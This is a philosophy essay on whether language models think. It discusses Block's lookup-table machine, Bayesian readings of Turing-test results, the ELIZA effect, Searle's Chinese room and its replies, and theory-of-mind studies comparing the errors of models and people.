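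Earlier arguments of this kind worked for pain but not for intelligence. A good enough actor can behave exactly as if in pain, so pain can't simply be pain behaviour. It is much harder to imagine something unintelligent that pretends perfectly to be intelligent, because pretending so well would itself seem to take intelligence. Block's machine is meant to be an example of something unintelligent that can do this.

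Block argues that his machine's kind of process can't amount to thought, but he doesn't claim that thought requires a human kind of process. Suppose people met Martians, traded with them, enjoyed their films and published in their journals, and then discovered that Martian minds use different mechanisms from human ones. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny the Martians intelligence on that ground. So for all Block has shown, a model that adds 36 and 59 by an unfamiliar method could be thinking, even though its process isn't human-like. Block admits that he can't say exactly what his machine lacks, but suggests that it may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving.

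Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows it to be unintelligent. McDermott notes that the machine depends on two conditions, which give this objection some support. The conversation must have a fixed time limit, and the judges must not compare notes, or they might discover that a single table governs all their conversations. A table could therefore pass each test even though its behaviour as a whole differs from a person's. Block replies that people's conversations have a time limit too, because people die.

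McDermott also questions whether the table is as stupid as it looks. If cognitive science one day produced a program that works as a human mind does, automatic rules could in principle transform it into a table that gives the same replies, much as a programmer replaces a slow calculation with a list of precomputed results. He argues that anyone who grants that the original program has thoughts should be willing to grant that the table has them too. This is a good reason to be less sure of the toaster comparison. But a transformation can preserve every reply while removing all the steps that led to it, and Block claims that those steps matter. McDermott's argument shows that this claim needs a defence, but it doesn't refute the claim.

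### Could a language model be a lookup table?

The forum post *Against LLM reductionism* lists several common ways to dismiss language models, including the idea that they just retrieve things from a massive lookup table. If that were literally true, Block's argument would apply directly to the models.

A rough calculation shows that it isn't. Suppose that a judge types 40 words in the course of a game, and that at each point there are ten words the judge might plausibly type. Both numbers are only illustrative. They allow 10^40 different conversations. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed in San Diego, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they hold

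$$405 \times 10^9 \times 16 \approx 6.5 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}$$

That leaves more than 10^27 conversations for every bit, so the model can't contain a separate stored reply for each one.

By the same numbers, a table of that size would soon fail. A ten-word reply is about 50 characters, or 400 bits as plain text, so 6.5 × 10^12 bits could hold about 16 billion replies. There are 10 billion possible opening messages of ten words. The table could therefore answer any first message of that length, but it would run out of space at the judge's eleventh word. Compressing the text to a tenth of its size would let the table handle one more word from the judge.

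Ten choices per word is a modest assumption. McDermott let the judge type up to 85 words at a time, mostly from the 10,000 most common, and estimated about 3 × 10^367 possible messages for a single turn. A table covering an hour-long conversation with 50 exchanges would then need more than 10^18,000 entries.

In practice, though, judges don't choose at random among all these possibilities. Many open with a greeting and ask what the contestant did today, and a model may well have seen almost the same exchange many times in training. Some replies could therefore be memorized. The calculation shows only that they can't all be, because a conversation soon reaches a combination of remarks that nobody could have stored.

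Limiting a program's size doesn't rule out shallow rules that apply to many conversations. If someone tells a program their name and asks for it back later, a lookup table needs a separate branch for every possible name. McDermott points out that a program that copies the name into a storage slot needs only one branch, which saves an enormous amount of space, yet it understands nothing about names. Block suggested that a small table plus a collection of such tricks might do as well as ordinary people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. McDermott replied that nobody had ever come close to passing that way, and that anyone who succeeded would have had to solve hard research problems about language and knowledge. Machines that pass now exist, but their rules came from training instead of being written by hand, and we can't tell from a model's size whether those rules are shallow or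 deep.

One could treat economy itself as the mark of intelligence. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid the explosion of possibilities that a table runs into. Language models avoid it, at least in the sense that they reply sensibly to far more conversations than they could store. Block has two answers. First, anyone who adds economy to the definition has accepted his main point, that the inner process matters. Second, economy may not be enough. He imagines a computer that is given the position and velocity of every particle in a philosopher's body and calculates how the typing fingers will move. It would type good philosophy indefinitely, with no explosion of stored replies, but Block thinks it would be doing physics, not philosophy. This intuition is much less secure than the one about the table, since the philosopher's reasoning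 would, in some form, be part of what the computer simulates.

### How much should a pass change anyone's mind?

Block's machine shows that a pass can't prove thought, but most evidence falls short of proof. Bayes' theorem gives a way to measure how strong a piece of evidence is. If *T* is the hypothesis that the system thinks, then

$$\frac{P(T \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } T \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid T)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)}$$

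The fraction on the far right gives the odds before the test. The fraction next to it, the likelihood ratio, compares how likely a pass would be if the system thinks with how likely it would be if the system doesn't. The table shows two examples with invented numbers.

| | Few systems could pass without thinking | Many systems could pass without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test that the system thinks | 10% | 10% |
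| Chance of a pass if it thinks | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a pass if it doesn't | 1% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | 80 | 1.33 |
| Probability after a pass that it thinks | 90% | 13% |

In both cases, the odds before the test that the machine thinks are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 80 gives 80 to 9, or a probability of 90%, while multiplying by 1.33 gives 1.33 to 9, or 13%. The same result should nearly convince an observer in the first case and barely change their mind in the second, because the cases differ only in how likely a system that doesn't think is to pass.

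When Turing wrote, it was reasonable to consider an unthinking machine very unlikely to pass, because it was hard to see how anyone could write a program that conversed like a person without giving it something like a mind. But a language model is pretrained to continue human writing accurately, so it would tend to sound human whether or not it thinks. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews raise the same problem for signs of sentience, the capacity to feel. An injured animal tending its wound is some evidence of pain, since the animal can't have learned the behaviour from human descriptions. A language model's training text is full of descriptions of pain, so its reports of pain are much weaker evidence.

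But training on human text doesn't guarantee that a system will pass. GPT-4o had such training, and with the short prompt it was no more convincing than ELIZA. This might be a reason to lower the 60% figure. At 20%, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the probability that a system thinks, given that it passed, is 31%. More conversational tests can't settle the right figure. To measure how often systems without thought pass, researchers would need a set of language models that everyone agrees don't think, and whether such models think is the question in dispute. Maudlin assumes they don't when he remarks that language models prove an unintelligent system can be smaller than the universe.

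*AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) examines a stricter rule that some scientists recommend because people see minds too readily. Under this rule, behaviour is evidence of a cognitive ability only if the system also has some feature that theory connects with that ability. In Rushing's probabilistic version, if the feature is missing, the behaviour must be equally likely whether or not the system has the ability, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The training of language models is a good reason to think that the ratio is low for conversation, but not that it is exactly 1 for every kind of behaviour, since a correct proof of a new theorem, for example, is harder to produce by imitation than a chat about the weekend.

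The ratio also depends on which ability *T* concerns. If *T* is the hypothesis that a model can keep track of what the other person has said, a pass is strong evidence, because the judge would soon notice if it couldn't. If *T* is that the model reaches its replies by the same steps as a person, a pass is weak evidence, because it is easy to imagine other ways of producing the same replies. Lookup tables make almost no difference in either case. A table would certainly pass, but no real system can be one, so the possibility adds nothing to the chance that an actual model passes without thinking.

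### The ELIZA effect

A machine could also pass without thinking if people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, published in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by looking for key words. Block describes how it worked. The program ranked "father" above "everybody", so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It also swapped "you" and "I" to turn a complaint into a question. If it found no key word, it could return to an earlier remark, for example by asking a user whether what she had just said was connected with her boyfriend making her come there. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private.

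The tendency to attribute human qualities to such a program is now called the ELIZA effect. Block finds it absurd that whether a machine thinks should depend on how gullible its judges are. He adds that judges can be too strict, and might reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

In their preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to check whether judges see humanity in any machine that talks. They reason that if judges do, ELIZA should benefit too. ELIZA won only 23% of its games, significantly less than half. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with the persona prompt both did significantly better than ELIZA among both students and Prolific workers.

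ELIZA sometimes won because of how the human contestant behaved. In one game that Jones and Bergen reproduce, the human was hostile, and the judge decided with 87% confidence that ELIZA was the human, explaining, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile."

So the judges could recognize a crude machine, and the ELIZA effect alone doesn't explain GPT-4.5's success. This control doesn't test whether the effect is stronger for a more fluent machine. The original ELIZA effect also didn't require anyone to mistake the program for a person, since some people attributed understanding to it even though they knew how it worked. Mistaking a machine for the human is different from judging that the machine understands.

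### Playing a part

GPT-4.5 passed the test while playing a young introvert who used slang. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Nature* in 2023 that all conversation with a language model is best described as role play. In their view, a model that writes "I grew up by the sea" is producing what a certain character would say, not stating a belief about its own past. They apply this even to the helpful assistant, a character that training has made the default.

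Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly picks an object before answering questions about it. A model may write that it has thought of something, answer a series of questions consistently and then name an object. But if the user makes it generate the last answer again, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. In that case, the model had not chosen an object before answering, so it produced a human-looking conversation through a process that no honest human player would use. A model that writes hidden notes before it replies could record a choice there, so the example doesn't apply to every system.

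The role-play view is a good reason not to take a persona's statements at face value. It is a weaker argument that passing the test shows nothing, because Turing's game has always required the machine to hide that it is a machine. McDermott notes that a convincing contestant would need false memories, such as of eating strawberries and cream, or judges would become suspicious.

Pretending to have an ability is also different from pretending to have had an experience. An actor can play a grieving widow without being one, and he can play a chess champion in a film because the script supplies the moves. But if he beats a stranger from positions he has never seen, he can play chess, whatever part he is playing. Playing a competent person convincingly without a script takes competence. Block concedes much the same when he says that perfect pretenders to intelligence are hard to conceive, and he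 needed an impossibly large script to produce one. The storage calculation shows that language models don't have such a script.

The competence needed to play a character depends on what the judges ask. To play a bored teenager from San Diego, the model had to follow a conversation, remember what it had already claimed and respond in a suitable tone. These abilities were real even though the character was invented. But most judges made small talk, so the role rarely required difficult reasoning. Passing the test is also no evidence that the model had the character's biography or feelings.

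### Performance, process and interpretation

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sorts views about the minds of language models into two camps. Inflationists hold that at least some descriptions of models in mental terms are accurate or appropriate, and deflationists deny this. Inflationism in this sense is modest, since someone could accept that a model knows the capital of France while denying that it wants anything or reasons as people do. People who disagree about the conversational tests often already disagree about what would make a mental description of a model true.

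Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks consider broad enough performance sufficient evidence of general intelligence. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. On that definition, performance is the right evidence, and it would be odd to deny that a system is intelligent because it works in an unfamiliar way. But the definition covers only what a system can do, so a machine that meets it may be human-like only in what it achieves. The four researchers don't claim that passing a Turing test alone is enough, so even on their view the San Diego results by themselves don't show that a machine thinks.

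Block and Maudlin both require the right kind of inner process, but they define it differently. Block excludes processes that merely echo someone else's intelligence, but he allows for minds quite unlike ours. Maudlin wants reason to believe that the system does something appropriately similar to what people do. His standard is much closer to requiring a human-like process, but it is harder to apply because, as he admits, nobody yet knows how the human process works.

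Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that beliefs best explain, and that this requires no special kind of inner process. Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of this approach, used chess computers as an example. The practical way to predict such a machine's next move is to treat it as wanting to win and knowing the rules. If this works reliably over a wide range of situations, then on Dennett's view there is no further fact about whether the machine really has those beliefs and desires. On this view, a language model believes that Paris is the capital of France if attributing that belief to it lets us correctly predict how it answers questions, plans a trip and corrects someone else's essay.

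Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reached a similar conclusion in 2025 without relying on a theory of what belief is. They start with ordinary descriptions of what models do, such as answering a question or making a suggestion. Answering a question normally involves knowing something, and knowing something involves believing it, so they infer a full set of mental states from these descriptions. The argument depends on the initial descriptions being correct. A deflationist will say that the model only produces text that looks like an answer, and Cappelen and Dever argue at length that such redescriptions are unwarranted.

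Interpretationism has trouble with Blockhead. The easiest way to predict the replies from Blockhead's lookup table would be to ask what Aunt Bertha believes, so the table seems to have her beliefs. An interpretationist can accept this, or can say that an impossible machine is a poor guide to real ones. Persona prompts raise a more practical difficulty. The same model can play a flat-earther in one conversation and an astronomer in the next, and each character's beliefs predict the replies well until the prompt changes. An interpretation of the model itself has to account for both conversations, and for how the model responds when someone rewords a question or changes an irrelevant detail. If such changes alter its answers, the belief explains less than it appeared to, which weakens the case for attributing it.

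## How do language models differ from the programs Searle wrote about?

Unlike Block's lookup table, which nobody could build, the programs that John Searle discussed in 1980 existed. They could handle only a tiny range of subjects, whereas language models can converse about almost anything. If Searle's argument relied on the limits of those programs, it doesn't apply to the machines that pass conversational tests, but otherwise building more capable machines doesn't answer it.

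### Three early programs

Searle's main example was a story-reading program from Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's group at Yale. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) illustrates the program's task with a story about a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant. The hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and the man storms out without paying or leaving a tip. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story never mentions eating. In another version, the man is very pleased with the hamburger, leaves a large tip and pays his bill, and people say he ate it.

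The program could answer such questions too. Lehnert (1975), in *What Makes SAM Run?*, explains that SAM (short for Script Applier Mechanism) relied on scripts, which hold everyday knowledge that people use without thinking. A restaurant script lists the roles, such as customer, waiter and food, and the usual order of events, from entering and sitting down to ordering, eating, paying and leaving. It also has branches for common variations, such as walking out after a bad meal. SAM translated each sentence of the story into a formal notation, then matched the result against the script, putting the man in the customer's role and the hamburger in the food's. It then filled in the events that the story had skipped. For example, if the man ordered and later paid, SAM added that he ate, but if he left angrily over burnt food, the story matched a branch without any eating. In one demonstration,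 SAM answered "Probably" when asked whether a customer had sat down, because sitting down was in the script but not in the story.

Lehnert notes that scripts suit common situations that vary little or predictably, such as taking a bus or paying bills. SAM failed in other situations. In *Plans*, Schank and Abelson admitted that nobody could write a script for every story. They thought a script for getting stopped for speeding would work perfectly well, but that people must also have more general ways of planning for situations they rarely meet. If the burnt hamburger had set off the fire alarm and the customers had ended up on the pavement, the restaurant script would have contained nothing to match those events.

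Scripts were also a theory of how people read. Bower, Black and Turner (1979) point out that if John later has tomato stains on his shirt, a reader can guess from the restaurant scene how the stains got there. They ran experiments to test the theory, starting with how people organize their knowledge of routine activities. So SAM's designers were trying to make it process stories the way people do, which the developers of language models were not.

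ELIZA was much simpler. One of its keyword rules could turn "I am ..." into "How long have you been ...?", which makes sense as a reply to "I am unhappy" but not to "I am the eldest of three". The program had no representation of unhappiness or siblings.

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, was more impressive. It moved blocks, cones and pyramids around in a simulated box and answered questions about what it had done. After putting a green cone on a red block, it could work out which cone "the cone" referred to. It could also report that it had moved one block to clear another. If a user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, it could build one. But about 50 words were enough to describe its entire world. Winograd later said that he had worked through the program's famous demonstration line by line, and that the program had only some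 chance of answering a question outside it.

### The Chinese room

Searle argued against strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and that its program explains how people understand. He did not object to using programs to test theories of the mind, which he called weak AI.

He imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but has rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he returns answers. The rules are so good that his answers look exactly like those of a native speaker. He also answers questions about stories in English, and from outside the two sets of answers seem equally good. But he understands only the English ones. The argument runs:

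1. According to strong AI, running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese.
2. Whatever the program, a person who knows no Chinese could run it by following rules about the shapes of symbols.
3. That person would still not understand Chinese.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding, and a computer doesn't understand just because it runs one.

These steps don't depend on how limited SAM was. Searle wrote that the details of Schank's programs made no difference, and that the argument applied equally to ELIZA, SHRDLU and any Turing machine simulation of the mind. (A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that can carry out any step-by-step calculation.) He had already assumed a program that nobody could tell from a native speaker. In the version in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990), people outside ask the room for its favourite colour,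 a question much like those the San Diego judges asked, and it answers that it likes blue best but is also fond of green.

A language model is a program in Searle's sense. A person could do the arithmetic for attention and softmax on paper and roll dice to choose among the likely tokens. If Searle's argument works at all, it applies to GPT-4.5 as well as to SAM.

Searle's conclusion is narrower than many people assume, however. He denied only that a program guarantees thought. He stressed in 1990 that he had not tried to prove that computers can't think. Brains think, and they are computers in the trivial sense that a computer could simulate them at some level. Applied to GPT-4.5, his argument would show that neither its program nor its conversation is enough to establish that it understands, but showing that it doesn't understand would take a further argument.

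### What has changed since 1980

| | SAM, ELIZA and SHRDLU | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the rules | Programmers wrote them | Training set the weights |
| Range | Routine events, one style of interview, a box of blocks | Almost anything people write about |
| What the program operates on | Words and symbols that a programmer can read | Long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret one by one |
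| An unforeseen question | No answer, a stock reply or an admission of ignorance | Usually a fluent answer, which may be false |

When SAM answered correctly, a sceptic could say that the programmers had done the thinking when they worked out what happens in restaurants. That is much harder to say of a language model. Nobody told Llama-3.1-8B how to find the month six months after August, and researchers had to investigate to discover that it adds 8 and 6. This doesn't answer Searle's argument, because the man in the room can follow rules wherever they came from. But learning does complicate Searle's claim that the meaning computers appear to have is only in the minds of the people who program and use them. Developers of a language model don't assign meanings to its weights, so he would have to include the millions of people who wrote the training text.

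Range removes another reason for doubt, since a program that can discuss only restaurants clearly doesn't understand stories as people do. It doesn't affect an argument about a room whose answers were already perfect. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, disagrees. A questioner could ask the room, in Chinese, to add any two numbers. No finite rule book can list all the answers, so the book must contain a general method, and Choi locates the intelligence in the book. His measure compares the number of independent outputs a system can produce, *N*, with the length of its description in bits, *C*:

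$$I = \frac{\log_2 N}{C}$$

A table of the 100 products of one-digit numbers, at about 7 bits each, scores (log₂ 100)/700, or roughly 0.01, and the score falls as the table grows. The score of a fixed method for multiplying numbers of any length rises without limit, because *N* grows while *C* stays the same. Choi says such a method "knows" multiplication. In his view, meaning in such a domain is the selection and ordering of functions that produces correct answers, so correct symbol manipulation is enough for meaning wherever correctness can be specified.

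The measure captures something that SAM largely lacked, but it doesn't refute Searle, who accepted from the start that a program could give correct answers and denied that this amounts to understanding. Choi's result depends on a definition of meaning that Searle would reject. Language models don't clearly meet Choi's own standard in arithmetic either, since those that Bie and colleagues tested without the ability to run code became less accurate as the numbers got longer.

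Language models also fail differently from earlier programs. When a user mentioned a steeple before defining it, SHRDLU replied that it didn't know the word. A language model may invent an answer instead. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, gives the example of a model that put a company's cash balance at $1.4 billion when it was $679 million. Applying Searle's point to attempts to reduce such errors, she argues that a student who corrects a mistake grasps the principle behind the correction, while a model only adjusts to statistical patterns.

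False answers alone don't establish this, because people also make things up and misremember. An experimenter could check whether a model's correction carries over to new problems that depend on the same principle. The result would be evidence about how the model works, but it wouldn't change the conclusion of Searle's argument, which he meant to apply to any program.

### Symbols and patterns

The change from readable symbols to lists of numbers bears more directly on Searle's argument. In 1990 he restated the argument using the distinction between syntax (the formal rules for manipulating symbols) and semantics (what the symbols mean). He argued that programs are purely syntactic, that minds have semantic contents, and that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, so a program is not sufficient for a mind. The Chinese room is his support for the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

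In a symbolic program, the rules manipulate symbols that also stand for things, as ELEPHANT stands for elephants. Someone who runs the program by hand can inspect the symbol and find only a shape. In *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, Chalmers (1992) points out that neural networks separate these two roles. Their rules apply to individual units and connections, which stand for nothing on their own, while any meaning belongs to patterns of activity across many units. Someone running a network by hand would find no meaning in the individual units even if the patterns had meaning. Chalmers therefore considers networks less vulnerable to Searle's argument than symbolic programs.

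A language model's tokens are ordinary symbols, which the man in Searle's room would see enter and leave as numbers. But between input and output, he would be multiplying and adding the values in the model's vectors.

Searle responded to neural networks by imagining a Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English and do the work of a network's nodes and connections. None of them understands Chinese. He also argued that one man working in sequence can do any calculation that many units do in parallel, so the original Chinese room argument still applies.

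Churchland and Churchland (1990) found the gym less convincing than the room in *Could a Machine Think?*, published in the same issue of *Scientific American*. They replied that a whole brain can understand English even though no single neuron does. They also calculated that a fair simulation of a brain, with a person for each neuron and a child running along each connection, would need at least 10^14 people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They would expect such a system to think unless there was evidence against it.

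They also claimed that the argument doesn't apply to networks, because networks don't work by applying rules to structured symbols. That is less persuasive for language models, which run on ordinary digital chips by exact rules of arithmetic. Searle is right that one man could do the same calculation, but this doesn't tell us whether the patterns in the calculation have meaning, as Chalmers suggested they might. Chalmers's point weakens the room's support for Searle's claim about syntax, but it doesn't show that any particular network's patterns mean anything.

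### Does the whole room understand?

The most common objection, which Searle called the systems reply, is that the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese, even though the man alone doesn't.

Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do everything in his head. Then there would be nothing in the system that wasn't in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), John McCarthy compared the man to Mr Hyde and the Chinese-speaking process he carries out to Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy held that Jekyll does, provided that certain other conditions for understanding are met. Chalmers reports that many critics similarly accuse Searle of confusing two systems in the same place. If a computer runs an address book and a chess program at the same time,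 the chess program's lack of addresses doesn't show that the computer has none.

Searle also considered this version. He argued that the part of the man that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. The only reason to credit the Chinese part with understanding is that it produces the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the question in dispute. He added that the stomach also processes information in some sense, and nobody thinks it understands anything.

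Searle later argued that symbols have no meaning of their own because anyone can interpret them in different ways. The man might decide that the Chinese symbols stood for chess moves, and someone looking through the window might treat them as stock-market predictions. Such reinterpretation is plausible for a few symbols, but much less so for a long conversation. A scheme that turned an hour of Chinese conversation into a legal game of chess would have to be so contrived that most of the chess would come from the scheme.

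Searle is right that the systems reply gives no positive evidence of understanding. But he needed to show that nothing in the room understands, and the man's ignorance doesn't show that.

### Running a language model by hand

The man's task looks very different if his rule book is a modern language model. For each token, a model such as LLaMa-3.1-405B uses nearly every one of its 405 billion parameters in one multiplication and one addition:

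$$2 \times 405 \times 10^9 \approx 8.1 \times 10^{11} \text{ operations}$$

A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds. At one operation a second, without sleep, he would need

$$\frac{8.1 \times 10^{11}}{3.16 \times 10^7} \approx 25{,}600 \text{ years}$$

for a single token. Ten tokens would take over a quarter of a million years. Printed at 500 to a page, the parameters would fill 810 million pages, so memorizing them is no more realistic. If eight billion people divided the work equally, each would do about 100 operations, and a token could be ready in under two minutes if they could pass the numbers around instantly.

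One reading of these figures is that the Chinese room is persuasive because it gives us an unrealistic picture. We seem able to imagine the whole scene of a man with a rule book and some baskets of symbols, and we see no understanding in it, but nobody can imagine the real calculation that completely. Chalmers similarly noted that a single exchange might take days, months or years by hand, and that our intuitions tend to fail when something is this complex.

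Churchland and Churchland invented a parallel argument to show how such intuitions can mislead. Its premises are that electricity and magnetism are forces, and that forces are not sufficient for luminance, the essential property of light. It concludes that electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light. As proof, a man waves a magnet in a dark room, and the room stays dark. The conclusion is false, because light is an electromagnetic wave. The magnet does produce waves, but the man moves it too slowly, by a factor of about 10^15, for anyone to see them. Churchland and Churchland think Searle makes the same mistake when he infers from an apparent lack of understanding that rules for manipulating symbols could never produce it. They add that his claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics assumes almost everything he set out to prove.

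On the other reading, speed has nothing to do with understanding. Churchland and Churchland report that Searle himself holds this view, because a slow thinker would still be a thinker. Defenders of strong AI can hardly object, since they say that running the right program is enough, and a slow run goes through the same steps as a fast one.

Both readings are partly right. The 25,600 years don't make the man any more likely to understand Chinese, and they are no reason to think that a faster calculation would understand when a slower one wouldn't. But they do weaken the intuition that nothing else in the room could understand, because that intuition relied on being able to survey the room. The argument therefore still depends on the systems reply, and a realistic picture of the calculation makes that reply harder to dismiss as absurd.

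### Robots, simulated brains and causal powers

According to the robot reply, a computer would understand if it controlled a body that could see and act. Searle noted that people who give this reply already concede that manipulating symbols isn't enough, because they add a causal connection with the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know where the symbols come from or what they do. The same answer would apply to a language model that accepts photographs, since the model receives an image as more numbers.

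The brain-simulator reply proposes a program that copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the neurons with water pipes and had the man open and close the valves according to the rules. Correct Chinese comes out, but Searle thought it absurd to say that the man, the pipes or the two together understand it.

Searle denies that the water pipes understand, even though they go through the same steps as the speaker's brain. His argument therefore can't show that a language model's steps differ from a person's. Showing a difference would require evidence about what happens inside the model.

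Turing had argued that people have only behaviour to go on when they credit each other with thought. Searle replied that his question was what we attribute to other people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. He accepted that we would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved like a person, but thought we would stop once we learned that it was running a formal program, because we could then explain its behaviour without a mind. That leaves open why explaining the behaviour by a program should rule out a mind, since a complete account of someone's neurons wouldn't normally lead us to conclude that she had no thoughts.

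Searle argued that brains have causal powers that programs lack. He compared a simulated mind to a simulated stomach, which can't digest pizza. He also appealed to causal powers in replying to the example of the magnet in the dark room. Physics explains light by what electromagnetic waves cause, he wrote, whereas formal symbols can only cause the program's next step. A defender of computational theories can reply that a running program is a physical process, and that its pattern of causes and effects might be what matters for thought. Chalmers describes this as the assumption behind AI research since Turing. The comparison with digestion doesn't refute this assumption, because a simulated calculator gives real answers to sums, and it is unclear whether understanding is more like digestion or calculation.

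Searle never claimed that only biological systems could have the powers needed for a mind. He thought that Martians with different brain chemistry might have minds, and that whether they could was an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could support photosynthesis. In 1990 he left open whether silicon chips could think, but he considered it scientifically out of the question that existing computers might give off consciousness as they give off heat.

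Churchland and Churchland asked which of the brain's causal powers Searle thought a mind needs, since an artificial mind surely doesn't need some of them, such as the power to smell bad when it rots. They described chips that Carver Mead and his colleagues at Caltech had modelled on the retina of a cat and the inner ear of a barn owl. The chips responded to real light and sound in much the same way as the organs, without any of the organs' chemicals. Searle could identify a mechanism for some kinds of thirst, in which the hormone angiotensin II makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire, but he had none for understanding a sentence. His criterion therefore can't be used to check whether a chip running a language model has the required powers.

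## Do models succeed and fail on the same problems as people?

Psychologists can test whether a model's answers follow a human-like pattern by giving the model and people the same problems and comparing their answers. But no test can yet show whether a chip has the causal powers that Searle thought a mind needs.

Shared errors are better evidence of this than similar scores. If two students both get 90% in an exam, the examiner learns that both know the subject, though they may have learned it in quite different ways. If they also gave the same wrong answers, she will suspect that the answers have a common source. Suppose both missed the same ten questions, each with three wrong options. If the wrong options were equally tempting and the students worked independently, the chance that they would agree on all ten is

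$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{10} \approx \frac{1}{59{,}000}$$

Some wrong options tempt almost everyone. Psychologists build problems around them because a mistake that most people make is a clue to how people reason.

A language model could make the same mistakes as people without reasoning as they do, because its training text contains those mistakes and many articles about them. A mistake that people never make is easier to interpret. Unless the test put the model at some special disadvantage, the model must be doing something different from what people do.

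### One false-belief story and its alterations

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and know. Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3.5 a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside. To say what Sam believes, a reader has to distinguish the bag's contents from her belief about them. GPT-3.5 seemed to do this. The model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100% when the story continued with what Sam found in the bag, and "chocolate" 99% when it continued with what she believed was inside. Kosinski concluded that the best models of the time did about as well as nine-year-olds.

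Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then changed details that should change the answer. He also altered a second story, in which John puts a cat in a basket and, while he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box.

| Alteration | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
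| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her about the popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
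| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

The model's answers were also inconsistent with each other. In the transparent-bag story, its answers were that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate, but was delighted to find it because she loved popcorn. When Ullman accidentally typed an extra space in the story, the model's answer for her favourite food changed to chocolate.

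Ullman argues, with an example from arithmetic, that eight failures can outweigh many successes. If a machine gets 100 items from the times tables right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it would be silly to give it 99% for multiplication. The failure suggests that it has memorized the tables and has no general method.

GPT-3.5's errors also differed from those of young children. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), which adapts child-development experiments for small language models, notes that children under about four tend to answer false-belief questions by saying that the character will look where the object actually is. Children who make this mistake have not yet separated belief from fact. GPT-3.5 made the opposite mistake and attributed a false belief to characters who could see the truth, apparently because it was following the usual plot of such stories.

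### Misleading scores

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave a wider set of tests to people and to GPT-4, LLaMA2-70B and GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They tested 1,907 people in all, with about 50 taking each test in the main battery. Each model took each of those tests in 15 separate chats. Because the models might have seen the published test items in training, the researchers wrote new ones with the same logic.

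People and models all scored close to 100% on ordinary false-belief stories. GPT-4 outscored people at understanding irony and hints, and scored lower than them only on the faux pas test. In one story from that test, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. One question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer is no, but GPT-4 often replied that the story didn't include that information.

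Strachan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had reached the right conclusion but answered too cautiously to commit to it. When they asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered every question correctly, so its low score on the original version had hidden an ability. LLaMA2-70B had beaten people on that version, but further tests suggested that it tended to say that characters didn't know things whatever the story implied, so its high score may not have reflected an ability to infer what they knew.

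Strachan and colleagues also tested 757 people on stories altered in the way Ullman's were. The GPT models did badly, as Ullman had found, but people also failed on half of the alterations. This seriously weakens any argument that a model lacks a theory of mind just because it fails on these stories. People also make mistakes on ordinary false-belief questions. They were right 83% of the time on the set used in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026).

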